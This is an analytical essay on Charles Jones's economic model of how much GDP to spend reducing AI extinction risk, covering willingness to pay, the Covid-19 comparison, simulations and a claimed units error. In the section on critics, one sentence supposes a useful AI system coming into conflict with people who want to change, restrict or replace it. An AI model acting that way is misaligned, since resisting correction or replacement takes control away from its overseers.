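The lower answer is a willingness to pay 28% of a year's consumption, not 28% of GDP as Jones describes it in his paper on AI. Americans consume about two-thirds of GDP, so it is about 18% of GDP. That is still several times the roughly 4% of GDP that the United States lost.

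The correction lowered Hall and colleagues' estimate by trillions of dollars. They valued the threatened lives at $6.1 trillion, or 41% of consumption, while the linear calculation would have given more than $10 trillion. Greenstone and Nigam, two economists at the University of Chicago, had estimated $7.9 trillion for a million fewer deaths. Hall and colleagues attribute more than the whole difference between the two estimates to their allowance for diminishing marginal utility. The economist Luigi Zingales had put the loss at $65 trillion, more than four years of American consumption. He assumed 7.2 million deaths and 50 lost years for each, and he did not account for what people could afford.

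Covid-19 differs from an AI catastrophe in two ways, which have opposite effects on the answer. First, the virus mostly killed old people, whereas extinction would kill the young as well. If a disease killed 0.81% of Americans at random and each victim lost 40 years, the exact answer with Hall and colleagues' other assumptions would rise from 41% to 66%. Second, people protected themselves from the virus by shutting down much of the economy at once, so the single-year formula is the right one for Covid-19, but most spending on AI safety could be spread over the years before the danger. In the running example, removing a 0.44% risk of extinction in ten years' time is worth about 5% of consumption a year. That is a much smaller percentage than 28%, but it adds up to about half a year's consumption over the ten years.

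Even in a sudden crisis, a country can spread some of the cost over time. Hall and colleagues point out that it could cut investment as well as consumption, which would defer part of the sacrifice and give an answer between the exact and linear ones. A country can also borrow abroad, but the world as a whole has nobody to borrow from, so a global programme would have to come out of current consumption or out of investment that would have made people richer later.

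They also assumed that everyone consumes the same amount and gives up the same share, but lockdowns hit low earners harder. At θ = 2, a one-percentage-point rise in the variance of log consumption does as much harm as a 1% fall in everyone's consumption, so a programme whose costs fall mainly on poor people is worth a smaller sacrifice on average. The same would be true of a programme to make AI safer.

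### One budget for every catastrophe

People may pay less to prevent two disasters than the sum of what they would pay to prevent each one alone, because paying to prevent the first leaves them poorer, so any further sacrifice hurts more. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows this in its simplest example, where two disasters are certain to strike at a later date and each would halve consumption. With θ = 2, people would pay 40% of their consumption, now and at the later date, to prevent either one while the other still happens. To prevent both, they would pay only 60%, rather than 80%.

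The difference can change what a government should do. Suppose preventing each disaster costs 35% of consumption. Preventing either one alone passes a cost-benefit test, since people would pay 40%. But once they have paid for one, preventing the other is worth only 33% of what they have left, so the government should prevent only one. Preventing both is better than doing nothing but worse than preventing one.

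Martin and Pindyck derive a general rule, which is simple at θ = 2. For each disaster, the relevant ratio is the share of consumption people would pay to avert it divided by the share they would have left. These ratios add up across disasters, although the shares people would pay don't. In the extinction example the ratio is δK. If there were ten separate threats, each with a 0.1% chance of killing everyone, and people had to pay within a year, removing any one of them would be worth 10.9% of consumption. Adding up ten separate estimates would therefore justify spending up to 109%. The ratios add up to 1.22, so removing all ten threats is worth 55%, the same as removing a single risk of 1%.

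Each project to prevent a disaster takes a share of the consumption left after the previous ones, and when utility is curved enough, the combined loss of utility is greater than the sum of the separate losses. Martin and Pindyck summarise this as "benefits add, costs multiply". A government can therefore go wrong by starting with the disaster that looks most worth preventing. In one of their examples, people would pay 50% of consumption to avoid the first disaster, which costs 33% to prevent, and 37.5% to avoid each of two others, which cost 20% each. If the government could prevent only one disaster, it should choose the first, but if it can prevent any number, it should prevent only the other two.

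They also apply the method to seven real threats, using what they call very rough numbers. At θ = 2, people would permanently give up 15.9% of consumption to avoid deadly pandemics, 8.6% to avoid nuclear terrorism and between 1% and 6% for each of five others, including floods and a climate catastrophe. These amounts add up to 46%, but people would give up only 34% to avoid all seven. Preventing any one of the threats would be worth more than it costs, yet the best plan doesn't prevent earthquakes or the climate catastrophe. At θ = 4, the best plan prevents the climate catastrophe but not earthquakes, bioterrorism or storms. With logarithmic utility, a government can judge each project by itself.

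Most of that analysis treats catastrophes as losses of income. In their later paper, Martin and Pindyck add catastrophes that kill people but leave the survivors' consumption unchanged. They assume a VSL of seven times lifetime consumption, compared with 4.5 in the running example. With that VSL and θ = 2, an event that kills a random 5% of the population, roughly the toll of the 1918 flu, does as much harm as a 26% fall in everyone's consumption. Killing 10% does as much harm as a 41% fall, which is less than double the 26%, for the same reason that the exact willingness to pay is below the linear figure.

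They conclude that people would permanently give up more than 10% of their consumption to avoid future pandemics. Part of that amount is due to the risk of economic collapses, which would leave people poorer and make further losses harder to bear. Again, the amounts can't simply be added together. If avoiding pandemics were worth 20% of consumption and avoiding economic collapses 10%, avoiding both would be worth more than 20% but less than 28%.

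They justify using the value of a statistical life (VSL) for this by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives any one person only a small chance of dying. The same argument applies to a 1% risk from AI, but it is weaker for people who put the risk at 10% or more.

Other threats affect how much to pay for AI safety in several ways. Money already committed to preventing pandemics lowers the amount by leaving people with less to spend. The danger of a future economic collapse can raise it if people would be poorer when the time came to pay. A second threat of extinction lowers it, because people saved from AI might die anyway. Jones suggests allowing for this by discounting the future more heavily. If there were a 10% chance that something else would kill everyone by the same date, K would fall from 122 to about 110, and a small cut in the risk from AI would be worth a tenth less.

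## How does Jones's model arrive at a share of GDP?

Jones begins with Covid-19, which killed about 1.3 million Americans. The United States lost nearly 4% of GDP as people cut back on work, travel and shopping. He puts the mortality rate at about 0.3%, although 1.3 million deaths is closer to 0.4% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that large, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

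If 4% of one year's GDP is a reasonable response to a 0.3% risk of death, then a 1% risk would justify about 13% of a year's GDP, or 1.3% a year for ten years. Jones doesn't do this calculation, but the result is close to his headline figure of 1%.

The comparison is loose, because 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the precautions, and the lost output should be weighed against the deaths that were avoided. Hall, Jones and Klenow's two projections for an unchecked epidemic were 0.44% and 0.81% of the population, so the country avoided losing roughly another 0.14% to 0.5% of its people. The lost output was 4% of GDP, or about $3,400 a person, which works out to between $0.7 million and $2.4 million per life saved. Most of the people at risk were old, vaccines prevented many of the deaths, and some of the output would have been lost anyway. Even so, the pandemic doesn't show that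 Americans will pay $10 million per life to avoid a disaster.

Jones says that the analogy with Covid-19 has many limitations, including that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount. Chevalier adds that people who stayed at home mainly protected themselves, and that governments could give vaccines to their own citizens first. A country that makes AI safer protects everyone, so its response to Covid-19 may overstate what it would pay to reduce the risk from AI.

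In *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, slides for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) meeting, Danial Lashkari suggests climate change as another parallel. He puts current US spending on preventing it at about 0.6% to 1.2%, presumably of GDP. Climate change is also a slow threat, but its probabilities are easier to predict than those of an AI catastrophe.

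### The choice

The comparison with Covid-19 plays no part in the calculation itself. Jones assumes that companies will develop AI whatever happens and asks how much to spend on making it safer. One person stands for the whole population. They have an income y, spend x of it on safety and consume the rest, c. They choose x to make

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) βV

as large as possible, subject to c + x = y. As before, δ is the risk of extinction and βV is the discounted utility of the life still ahead at the danger date. The risk now depends on spending, so it has become δ(x).

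Suppose the person moves one more dollar from consumption to safety. They lose the utility of that dollar, u′(c). In return the risk falls by −δ′(x), where δ′(x) is the change in risk per extra dollar (a negative number), and each unit of risk removed is worth βV. Spending is optimal when the loss and the gain are equal:

u′(c) = −δ′(x) βV

Economists call this the first-order condition. Jones multiplies both sides by x and rearranges them to get

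s / (1 − s) = η × δ(x) × βV / (u′(c) c)

The left side, s/(1 − s), is safety spending divided by consumption, where s is the share of income that goes to safety. The right side has three factors: how effective spending is, how large the risk is, and how much the remaining life is worth in years of consumption. The elasticity η measures effectiveness as the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%.

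Jones puts cautious numbers into this formula. He multiplies an elasticity of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a value of life of 180 years of consumption to get 1.8%. The 180 doesn't allow for the wait until the danger date. Using 122, the value of remaining life in the running example, gives 1.2%. In his slides for the July 2025 NBER meeting, Jones gets the same 1.8% with an elasticity ten times as high and a risk of only 0.1%. He calls the elasticity of 0.01 plausible but cites no evidence for either elasticity.

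It is also hard to choose an elasticity in advance, because it depends on how much people already spend. If they spend almost nothing, 1% more is still almost nothing and barely changes the risk, so the elasticity is close to zero even if safety research works very well. The formula therefore describes the best amount but isn't enough to find it. Lashkari puts question marks beside the 0.01 and points out that it implies spending about $1,000 a person, whereas the full model's baseline is 16% of $86,000, or nearly $14,000.

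### How spending lowers the risk

To find the best amount, Jones needs a formula for the risk at every level of spending. He uses

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀ e^(−αNx)

With no spending, the risk is δ₀. The mitigable share φ is the fraction of that risk that unlimited spending could remove, so the risk never falls below (1 − φ)δ₀. Each of N people spends x, and α sets how quickly their combined spending reduces the risk. The exponential term gives this spending diminishing returns.

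α is hard to judge intuitively, so Jones calculates it from the effectiveness ξ, the fraction of the mitigable risk that spending one full year's GDP would remove. If the danger is T years away, people can spread that spending out by spending 1/T of GDP each year. This removes a fraction ξ of the mitigable risk if αN = −T ln(1 − ξ).

These are his values:

| | Baseline | Range in the simulation |
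|---|---|---|
| Risk without spending, δ₀ | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Mitigable share, φ | 0.5 | 0 to 1 |
| Effectiveness, ξ | 0.5 | 0 to 0.99 |
| Years until the danger, T | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of life today, in years of consumption | 180 | 90 to 270 |
| Curvature, θ | 2 | fixed |
| Yearly discount factor | 0.99 | fixed |

In the baseline, the risk is 1%, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending one year's GDP removes half of that removable part, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75%. A second year's GDP would lower it to about 0.63% and a third to about 0.56%.

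Jones's figure of 1% is lower than AI researchers' typical estimates. He cites a survey led by Katja Grace in which the median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the mean was above 10%. Lashkari warns that such answers are subject to framing effects, overconfidence and a tendency to pull extreme probabilities towards the middle. The last bias matters most here, because people who believe the risk is tiny would then give an answer of a few percent. Lashkari also quotes critics of the survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who thinks it concentrates on how much to worry instead of analysing the risks carefully. By using 1%, Jones allows for a good deal of exaggeration, but not for a true risk thousands of times smaller than the survey suggests.

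There is even less evidence for the values of φ and ξ. Jones doesn't derive them from data, and he ends his July slides by asking what evidence there is on whether spending reduces the risk.

### Solving the baseline

With this formula, an extra unit of spending lowers the risk by αNφδ₀e^(−αNx). At θ = 2 and an income of 1, marginal utility is 1/(1 − s)². Putting both into the first-order condition gives

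e^(αNs) = αN × φδ₀ × βV × (1 − s)²

In the baseline, αN is 10 × 0.693 = 6.93, the mitigable risk φδ₀ is 0.005, and βV is 122. Their product is 4.23, so the equation to solve is

e^(6.93s) = 4.23 (1 − s)²

The left side rises with s because the easiest reductions in risk come first. The right side falls because people who have already given up a lot miss each further dollar more. At s = 10%, the left side is 2.0 and the right side is 3.4, so more spending is worthwhile. At s = 20%, they are 4.0 and 2.7, so people are spending too much. The two sides are equal, at about 3.0, when s is 15.8%, which is Jones's baseline result.

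For the United States, that is nearly $5 trillion a year for ten years. Spending this much would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%, which is two-thirds of the largest reduction that spending could achieve.

Two features of the calculation make 15.8% too high. First, people in the model consume everything they don't spend on safety, so consumption and GDP are the same thing. But Jones measures the value of life in years of actual consumption, which is about two-thirds of GDP, so 15.8% of consumption is only a little over 10% of GDP. Second, and more seriously, the equation includes the cost of one year's payment but the benefit of ten years' payments. Correcting this mismatch of units lowers the answer a great deal. The results below are as Jones reports them, without either correction.

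He also gives an approximation that is easier to use:

s ≈ φδ₀βV − 1/(ξT)

The first term is willingness to pay to remove all of the mitigable risk, and the second adjusts for the effectiveness of spending. In the baseline they are 0.60 and 0.20, and subtracting the second from the first gives a share of 40%. The exact solution is less than half of that, because the approximation ignores most of the diminishing returns to safety spending and the fact that each further cut in consumption hurts more than the last. The approximation is more accurate when the share is small. If the risk without spending is 0.5%, it gives 10%, compared with an exact solution of 8.3%.

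### Changing one assumption at a time

Jones then varies the assumptions one by one. These are the main results:

| Change from the baseline | Optimal share of GDP | Mitigable risk removed | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 67% | 0.67% |
| Risk of 0.5% without spending | 8.3% | 44% | 0.39% |
| Risk of 2% without spending | 23.2% | 80% | 1.20% |
| Mitigable share of 0.2 | 5.9% | 33% | 0.93% |
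| Mitigable share of 0.8 | 20.8% | 76% | 0.39% |
| Effectiveness of 0.2 | 7.2% | 15% | 0.93% |
| Effectiveness of 0.8 | 12.5% | 87% | 0.57% |
| Danger in 5 years | 16.9% | 44% | 0.78% |
| Danger in 20 years | 10.2% | 76% | 0.62% |

He also tries values of life of $5 million and $15 million, and a case that gives some weight to future generations. The optimal share is above 5% every time.

The size of the risk and the mitigable share enter the equation only as a product, so a 1% risk of which half is removable justifies the same spending as a 10% risk of which a twentieth is removable. People who disagree about how likely AI is to kill everyone could therefore agree about the budget. A pessimist who puts the risk at 50% but thinks money could remove only a hundredth of it should spend the same 15.8% of GDP as someone who accepts the baseline. The mitigable share matters as much for spending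 as the size of the risk, although most public argument about AI risk is about its size.

People should spend a larger share of GDP each year if the danger is closer, because they have more life to lose and less time to act. The yearly share falls to 10.2% if the danger is 20 years away, but the spending adds up to about two years' GDP, compared with 1.6 years' GDP for a danger ten years away and 0.85 for one five years away.

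Spending on safety falls whether it is less or more effective than in the baseline. Less effective spending buys so little safety per dollar that few dollars are worth spending. When spending is very effective, the first dollars remove nearly all of the risk that money can remove, so spending more adds little. At an effectiveness of 0.8, people spend less than in the baseline and end up safer.

If we solve the equation for other values of effectiveness, the optimal share peaks at 15.9% when effectiveness is about 0.47. It falls to 7% at 0.99 and to zero at about 0.15. Jones's baseline of 0.5 is very close to this peak, so almost any other estimate of how well safety spending works, higher or lower, implies spending less than 15.8%.

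Jones keeps the curvature θ at 2 throughout. Lashkari estimates it at only about 0.3 to 0.8, based on studies of income and the VSL, but changing θ makes little difference to the baseline if the value of life stays the same. The optimal share is about 19% with θ = 0.5, 18% with θ = 1, and about 12% with θ = 5.

### Ten million simulations

Changing one assumption at a time can miss what happens when several are unfavourable at once, so Jones solves the model 10 million times. Each time, he draws the risk, the mitigable share, the effectiveness, the value of life and the years until the danger independently from the ranges in the first table, with every value in a range equally likely.

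The optimal share averages 8.1% of GDP across the draws. It is zero in 33.1% of them, because the risk is small or money does little to reduce it, and at least 1% in 65.1%. If the maximum risk is 10% instead of 2%, the average rises to 20.7%. The optimal share is then zero in 12.8% of the draws and at least 1% in 86.5%.

Only 1.8% of the original draws give an optimal share above zero but below 1% of GDP. The optimal share rises steeply once any spending is worthwhile, so it is nearly always either zero or large. Among the draws with some spending, it averages about 12%. Jones's finding that at least 1% is justified in most scenarios therefore means little more than that some spending is justified in most scenarios.

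The 65.1% is a share of the possibilities Jones chose to simulate, not the probability that spending 1% is right, and different ranges would give a different share. His range for effectiveness is particularly generous. Every value from 0 to 0.99 is equally likely, so in half of the draws, spending a year's GDP removes about half or more of the mitigable risk. The risk is above 0.2% in nine draws out of ten, and the simulation barely represents the view that it is probably below 1 in 10,000.

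Someone who doesn't know which draw describes the real world has to choose the same share for all of them. With Jones's equation and distributions, the share that gives them the highest expected utility is between 10% and 11%. This is higher than the average of 8.1% because the draws in which spending is very valuable affect expected utility more than the draws in which it is wasted.

This calculation assumes that people know the odds of each possibility, which they don't. Lashkari suggests considering people who dislike unknown odds and choose the policy that does best under the worst plausible assumptions. If only the size of the risk is in doubt, they would spend more. At a risk of 2%, the top of Jones's range, the optimal share is 23.2% of GDP. If the effectiveness of safety spending is also in doubt, the worst case is that it does nothing, so they would spend nothing.

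### What the one percent rests on

The baseline product of 4.23 is the value, in dollars, of the first dollar spent on safety. Jones's optimal share stays above 1% as long as that first dollar is worth at least $1.09. The size of the risk, the mitigable share or the value of life could therefore be almost four times lower, with the other two unchanged, without bringing the answer below 1%. His conclusion looks robust mainly because of this margin, but the mismatch of units is larger.

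The value of life is the best supported of these inputs. The risk estimate comes from opinions, which Jones discounts heavily. The mitigable share and the effectiveness are assumptions, and they affect the result more than a casual reader might think. On the baseline values, spending 1% of GDP every year for ten years would lower the risk by about 1 in 3,000, from 1% to about 0.97%. This would cost the United States about $3 trillion in total.

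Jones made his claim slightly more cautious between drafts. In January 2025, he wrote that investing at least 1% of GDP a year "is optimal" in most of the scenarios. By March, he had changed this to "can be justified", which he kept in the abstract of the published chapter.

In his August 2025 slides, Jones chose a lower figure, calling it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Shares this small are rare in his simulations, so he seems to have meant it as an amount that even sceptics should accept. Those who doubt that safety spending works at all would still reject it.

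### What other people made of it

Chevalier, who discussed the paper for the NBER, writes that its central message, that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk, "seems incontrovertible". Her doubts are about how much to spend and who would pay. In Jones's model, a single decision-maker spends on behalf of everyone and gets all of the benefit. Jones doesn't name an institution that could act this way, so Chevalier supposes that each national government would spend in proportion to its GDP. Writing in September 2025, she notes that Congress and the President had maintained asteroid defence in the 2026 budgets while reducing spending on AI risk.

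Lashkari calls the paper "admirably bold" and agrees that missing data is no reason to abandon an important problem. But he questions whether safety spending is separate from AI development, because most of the measures that experts propose would also change how companies develop AI, and some would slow it down. Jones leaves out the cost of receiving the benefits of AI later or not at all. Lashkari estimates that AI investment was about 1% of US GDP at the time, so Jones's minimum would have matched all US investment in AI, and his baseline would have been about 16 times as much.

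He also points out that people will learn more about the danger as the technology develops, whereas the person in Jones's model decides only once. If better information is likely soon, it may make sense to spend less now and keep the option of spending more later. It may also make sense to spend early on finding out how large the risk is. A model with a single decision can't distinguish between these policies.

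Finally, Jones raises catastrophes that leave people alive, such as mass unemployment or a permanent concentration of power. His calculation doesn't include them, so safety spending that also made them less likely would be worth more than he estimates.

The economist Joshua Gans was less persuaded. In *I think we will be ok*, he says that the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its improvement dramatically, and that this won't happen because AI is too valuable. He also argues that this value is reassuring. On the usual account, a superintelligent system would kill people because they threatened its existence, but people have no reason to threaten something so useful to them.

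This is a weak reason to spend nothing. A useful system could still conflict with people who wanted to change it, restrict it or replace it with a better one. Jones is also concerned that people could use AI to design a lethal virus, and Gans himself thinks malicious use deserves more attention. Gans has a stronger, practical objection that if the only effective measure is to slow AI down, a budget for safety research will achieve little, and the effectiveness of spending could be far below 0.5.

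A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten) had not read Jones's paper and asked how much reduction in risk it assumes per dollar. The parameters φ and ξ determine this. The commenter also noted that many people who try to reduce the risk from AI accuse one another of making it worse. In Jones's formula, more spending can never raise the risk. If some of the money helped companies build dangerous systems sooner, he would be overestimating the benefit, and none of his 10 million draws includes that possibility.

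The press focused on how far actual spending falls short of Jones's figure. DT Next's *Future-proofing*, a reprint of a New York Times article, compares Jones's 1%, about $300 billion a year, with an estimate by the software engineer Stephen McAleese that the world spent a little over $100 million in a year on reducing existential risk from AI. Jones's figure is about 3,000 times larger. McAleese's estimate comes from databases of grants, so it may leave out much of what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. The true gap is probably smaller, but it would still be very large if companies spent 20 times as much as the grant-makers.

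Jones has continued to defend the conclusion. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he said he couldn't give an exact number but that the right one was "way bigger than anything we're spending now". He said AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each prefers to race whatever the others do, even though all of them would be better off going slowly. He suggested taxing the specialised chips that AI runs on and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would also make racing more expensive, so it could help even if the research achieved little.

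Jones has since joined Anthropic, one of the companies in that race. SIEPR's *Stanford economist Charles Jones named to Federal Reserve task force* reports that he joined the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, and co-leads a Federal Reserve advisory group on productivity and jobs. The move can't have influenced the paper's results, but readers may want to bear it in mind when he comments on AI policy. In the Stanford podcast *Our AI future from abundance to apocalypse*, he talks about AI systems that could hack the electric grid or the financial system. Such attacks could do enormous damage without killing everyone, so the value of avoiding them would be in addition to the benefits included in his model.

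## How well must safety spending work to be worth its cost?

In a third of Jones's simulations, the best amount to spend on AI safety is nothing. To find out when this happens, Jones checks whether the first dollar is worth spending. If it isn't, no later dollar is either. The first dollar lowers the risk most, because safety spending has diminishing returns in his model, and people miss it least, because they haven't given anything up yet.

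### The condition for spending nothing

With no spending, consumption is 1 and so is marginal utility, so the first unit of spending costs one unit of utility. It lowers the risk by αNφδ₀, and each unit of risk removed is worth βV. People should spend nothing if the benefit is smaller than the cost:

αN × φδ₀ × βV < 1

αN equals −T ln(1 − ξ), which is close to ξT when the effectiveness ξ is small. The rest of the left side, φδ₀βV, is the willingness-to-pay term (WTP) from his approximation. Jones therefore shortens the condition to

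ξT × WTP < 1

In his baseline, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 years and WTP is 60% of a year's GDP, so the left side is 3. He then looks for assumptions that would bring it below 1. It would fall to 0.6 if the mitigable share or the effectiveness were a fifth as large, and to 0.3 if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%. In either case, people should spend nothing.

The short version is slightly too pessimistic. In the baseline, the exact left side is 4.23, which is the return on the first dollar from the previous section. If the mitigable share is 0.15, the left side is 0.9 in the short version, which implies no spending, but 1.27 in the exact version, which implies an optimal spending share of 2.7%.

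The condition doesn't depend on the curvature θ, which determines how quickly further sacrifices become painful and so matters only once people have started to pay. Two people who value their remaining lives equally will agree on whether to spend anything, even if different values of θ lead them to disagree about how much.

Jones also plots the combinations of assumptions that justify spending at least 0.5% of GDP, and notes that the boundary for spending anything at all looks almost the same.

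### Checking the units

The condition compares a cost with a benefit, so both must be in the same units. In Jones's drafts they are not.

The optimal share s is the share of GDP that people give up in each of the T years before the danger. A footnote confirms this by equating one year's GDP with a share of 1/T, or 10% a year for ten years. Giving up s therefore costs T × s years of income. But the value of remaining life, 122, is measured in years of consumption, and the equation compares it with s as if people gave up that share for only one year.

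In the baseline, people give up 15.8% of their consumption for ten years, or 1.58 years' worth. This lowers the risk by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth 0.0033 × 122, or about 0.41 years of consumption. They therefore give up almost four times what the extra safety is worth to them.

The problem is also visible without the equation. In his August 2025 slides, Jones gives the baseline assumption that spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That reduction is worth 0.3 years of consumption to the person in the running example, so it is not worth paying a year's income for.

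A third check is willingness to pay, which is 60% of a year's GDP for eliminating all of the removable risk, or about 6% a year over the decade. Optimal spending can't be higher than that, yet Jones's answer is 15.8% a year to remove two-thirds of that risk. His introduction correctly spreads the cost over time, turning $100,000 a person into 5% to 10% of income a year, but his model leaves out that step.

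Putting both sides in years means dividing the benefit by T. The condition for spending nothing becomes

−ln(1 − ξ) × φδ₀ × βV < 1

or roughly ξ × WTP < 1. In the baseline, the left side is 0.693 × 0.61 = 0.42. The first dollar returns 42 cents, and the best amount to spend is zero.

The danger's timing now matters only because it affects the value of the life still ahead. If the danger were five years away instead of ten, the first dollar would return 52 cents. If it were immediate, the return would rise to 62 cents, but this assumes, implausibly, that money would work just as well with no time to use it.

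Jones does not give these corrected figures, and neither Chevalier nor Lashkari raises the problem. The mismatch goes back to the January 2025 draft, where Jones uses the same footnote and value of life. The published chapter's abstract keeps the headline claim, and Gilson still reported an average of just over 8% in January 2026. The correction applies to the drafts, and to the published chapter if its equation is the same.

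### What the correction changes

Keeping Jones's other baseline assumptions but varying the risk gives these results:

| Risk without spending | Return on the first dollar | Optimal share of GDP each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.42 | 0 |
| 2.4% | $1.00 | 0 |
| 5% | $2.12 | 8.3% |
| 10% | $4.23 | 15.8% |
| 20% | $8.46 | 23.2% |

Each positive share equals the share Jones reports for a risk one-tenth as large. Spending 1% of GDP is justified only if the risk reaches about 2.6%, which is just above the lowest risk at which any spending is worthwhile.

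At a 1% risk, changing just one of the other assumptions doesn't help much. If money could remove the whole risk instead of half of it, the first dollar would return 85 cents. With an effectiveness of 0.8, it would return 98 cents, just short of breaking even. With the US health department's high VSL of $21.5 million, it would return 91 cents. At this risk, each of Jones's single changes that counts only living people leads to zero spending.

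If we apply the corrected condition to the distributions in his simulations, some spending is worthwhile in about 15% of the draws, compared with 67% in his results. When the maximum risk is 10% instead of 2%, some spending is worthwhile in about half of the draws, compared with his 87%.

Someone who has to choose a single share of GDP to spend without knowing which draw is true should look at the average return. With risks of up to 2%, the first dollar returns 52 cents on average, so they should spend nothing. With risks of up to 10%, it returns about $2.60, and the best single share is around 5% of GDP a year. Jones's conclusion now depends on the size of the risk, which made little difference before.

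Jones told Gilson that people don't need to believe in a 90% chance of disaster, because even a 1% chance justifies economically large actions. That claim doesn't follow from his baseline, but it could still be true if safety spending works better than he assumes.

### Could another reading remove the mismatch?

Lashkari seems to read the model differently. He calculates baseline spending as 16% of $86,000, a single year's income. If people paid that amount only once, the cost would be 0.158 years and the benefit would be 0.41 years, so the payment would easily be worth making.

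But this reading makes safety spending ten times as effective as Jones assumes. Spending a tenth of a year's GDP would remove half of the mitigable risk, whereas Jones says this takes a full year's GDP. If people spread the cheaper programme over the decade, the optimal share would be about 2% of GDP a year, not 15.8%. This reading is therefore consistent with the claim about 1% but not with the baseline figure.

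The units would also match if remaining life were worth 122 decades of consumption instead of 122 years. That would require a VSL of $100 million, about ten times what US agencies use.

The mismatch therefore has the same effect as assuming that safety costs a tenth of what Jones says it does. A reader who thinks safety is that cheap can accept something close to his headline result, but for a different reason than the one he gives.

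### The price of a smaller risk

Using dollars makes this comparison easier, though it makes Jones's baseline look slightly worse. A year's GDP is about one and a half times a year's consumption, so the first dollar spent on safety returns 28 cents instead of 42.

US GDP is about $29 trillion a year. If every dollar reduced risk as much as the first, a cut of 0.1 percentage points would cost the country $8.3 trillion. Shulman and Thornley assume that a cut of the same size costs less than $400 billion, about a twentieth as much. After they adjust for survivors, though, each American's risk of death falls by only 0.055 percentage points. On that basis, a cut of 0.1 points costs about $730 billion, or about an eleventh of the $8.3 trillion.

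In the running example, a 0.1-point cut for 340 million Americans is worth $2.3 trillion, or $6.8 million for each expected life saved. The competing assumptions lie on opposite sides of that amount:

| Assumption | Cost of cutting each American's risk by 0.1 points | Cost per expected life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Jones, average over a full year's GDP | $11.6 trillion | $34 million |
| Jones, first dollar | $8.3 trillion | $25 million |
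| Break-even | $2.3 trillion | $6.8 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, cautious | $730 billion | $2.2 million |
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred estimate | $145 billion | $0.4 million |

If reducing AI risk costs as much as Jones assumes, a country that values lives in the ordinary way shouldn't spend anything on AI safety when the risk of extinction is 1%. Under Shulman and Thornley's cautious assumption about cost, the same country gets back more than three dollars for each dollar it spends. The conclusions differ because the calculations assume different costs, and neither assumption comes from data on AI.

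Governments have bought protection from other disasters at prices closer to Shulman and Thornley's. Chevalier's rough figure for asteroid defence, $0.75 million per life, is equivalent to about $250 billion for a 0.1-point cut in risk. On the same measure, the output that the United States lost during Covid-19 is equivalent to roughly $230 billion to $830 billion. These comparisons show that a price well below break-even is possible, but they provide little evidence about the price of reducing AI risk. Asteroid defence also couldn't cut risk by 0.1 points at any price, because the total risk from asteroids is far smaller than that.

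Jones could be right about a $29 trillion programme and Shulman and Thornley also right about a $400 billion one, because the best projects may come early and later ones may achieve little. Suppose $400 billion cut each person's risk by 0.055 percentage points and $29 trillion cut it by 0.25, with the reduction in between proportional to spending to the power of 0.35. The best amount to spend would then be about $480 billion over the decade, or 0.17% of GDP a year.

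Jones's formula can't produce a small but worthwhile budget at these prices, though that could be the most realistic possibility. A single parameter sets the effectiveness of both the first dollar and a full year's GDP, so a pessimistic guess about enormous budgets makes small ones look bad too. This is partly why his answers are nearly always zero or large.

### How large do experts think the risk is?

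With the corrected units, the survey led by Katja Grace matters more than it did in Jones's draft. If its medians of 5% and 10% described the risk over the next ten years, they would justify spending 8.3% and 15.8% of GDP on safety, respectively, under Jones's other assumptions.

They don't describe that risk, however. The survey, which 2,778 researchers answered in late 2023, asked about human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and none of its questions set a ten-year deadline. One version of the question asked about the next 100 years, and the median answer was also 5%. If that risk were spread evenly over the century, it would be about 0.5% in the next decade, and the first dollar would return 21 cents. Toby Ord's estimate of 10% over a century is about 1% a decade, the same as Jones's baseline.

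But many people who worry about AI expect the risk to be concentrated in the years when AI systems first surpass people at most tasks, and few think it is constant. Someone who puts the risk at 5% for the century and expects half of it within ten years has a ten-year estimate of 2.5%, almost exactly at the threshold. The timing therefore matters about as much as the total, and the survey's headline question doesn't measure timing.

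In Jones's model, people die, but the 5% could also include futures in which they survive without any control over their society. Such a future might be nearly as bad as death or much better, and a respondent could have had either in mind. If half of the 5% consisted of futures that people would consider half as bad as dying, the equivalent extinction risk would be 3.75%.

One problem with the survey instead makes its risk estimates too low for Jones's purpose. Jones needs the risk that would exist if nobody spent anything on safety, but the researchers surveyed presumably assume that companies and governments will make some effort, which lowers their estimates.

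Some experts put the risk of extinction from AI much lower. Chevalier gives the chance of a city-destroying asteroid as 1 in 20,000 a year and of one that might end civilisation as 1 in 700,000, and notes that individual experts' estimates of the AI risk fall within that range. Over ten years, that is at most 1 in 2,000. At Jones's price, the first dollar spent would return about two cents. Even at Shulman and Thornley's price, a large programme could not achieve the cut of 0.055 percentage points they expect, because the total risk would be only 0.05%.

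The survey is therefore too weak to show whether the spending is worthwhile at Jones's price, because two equally plausible readings of it put the risk on opposite sides of the 2.4% threshold.

### How much would a given budget have to achieve?

Current safety spending is far smaller than any of these budgets. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes it as close to zero percent of GDP and very small compared with what the AI industry spends on research. Stephen McAleese estimates from grant databases that it is a little over $100 million a year, which is about 0.0004% of American GDP.

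Nobody needs to know the effectiveness of spending a full year's GDP to decide whether to add to so small a sum. It is enough to ask how far the extra money would have to lower the risk. With the values in the running example, counting only Americans' lives and assuming that Americans pay the whole bill, the answers are:

| Budget | Total over ten years | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
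| Another $100 million a year | $1 billion | 1 in 2.3 million |
| The most that Shulman and Thornley allot to AI | $10 billion | 1 in 230,000 |
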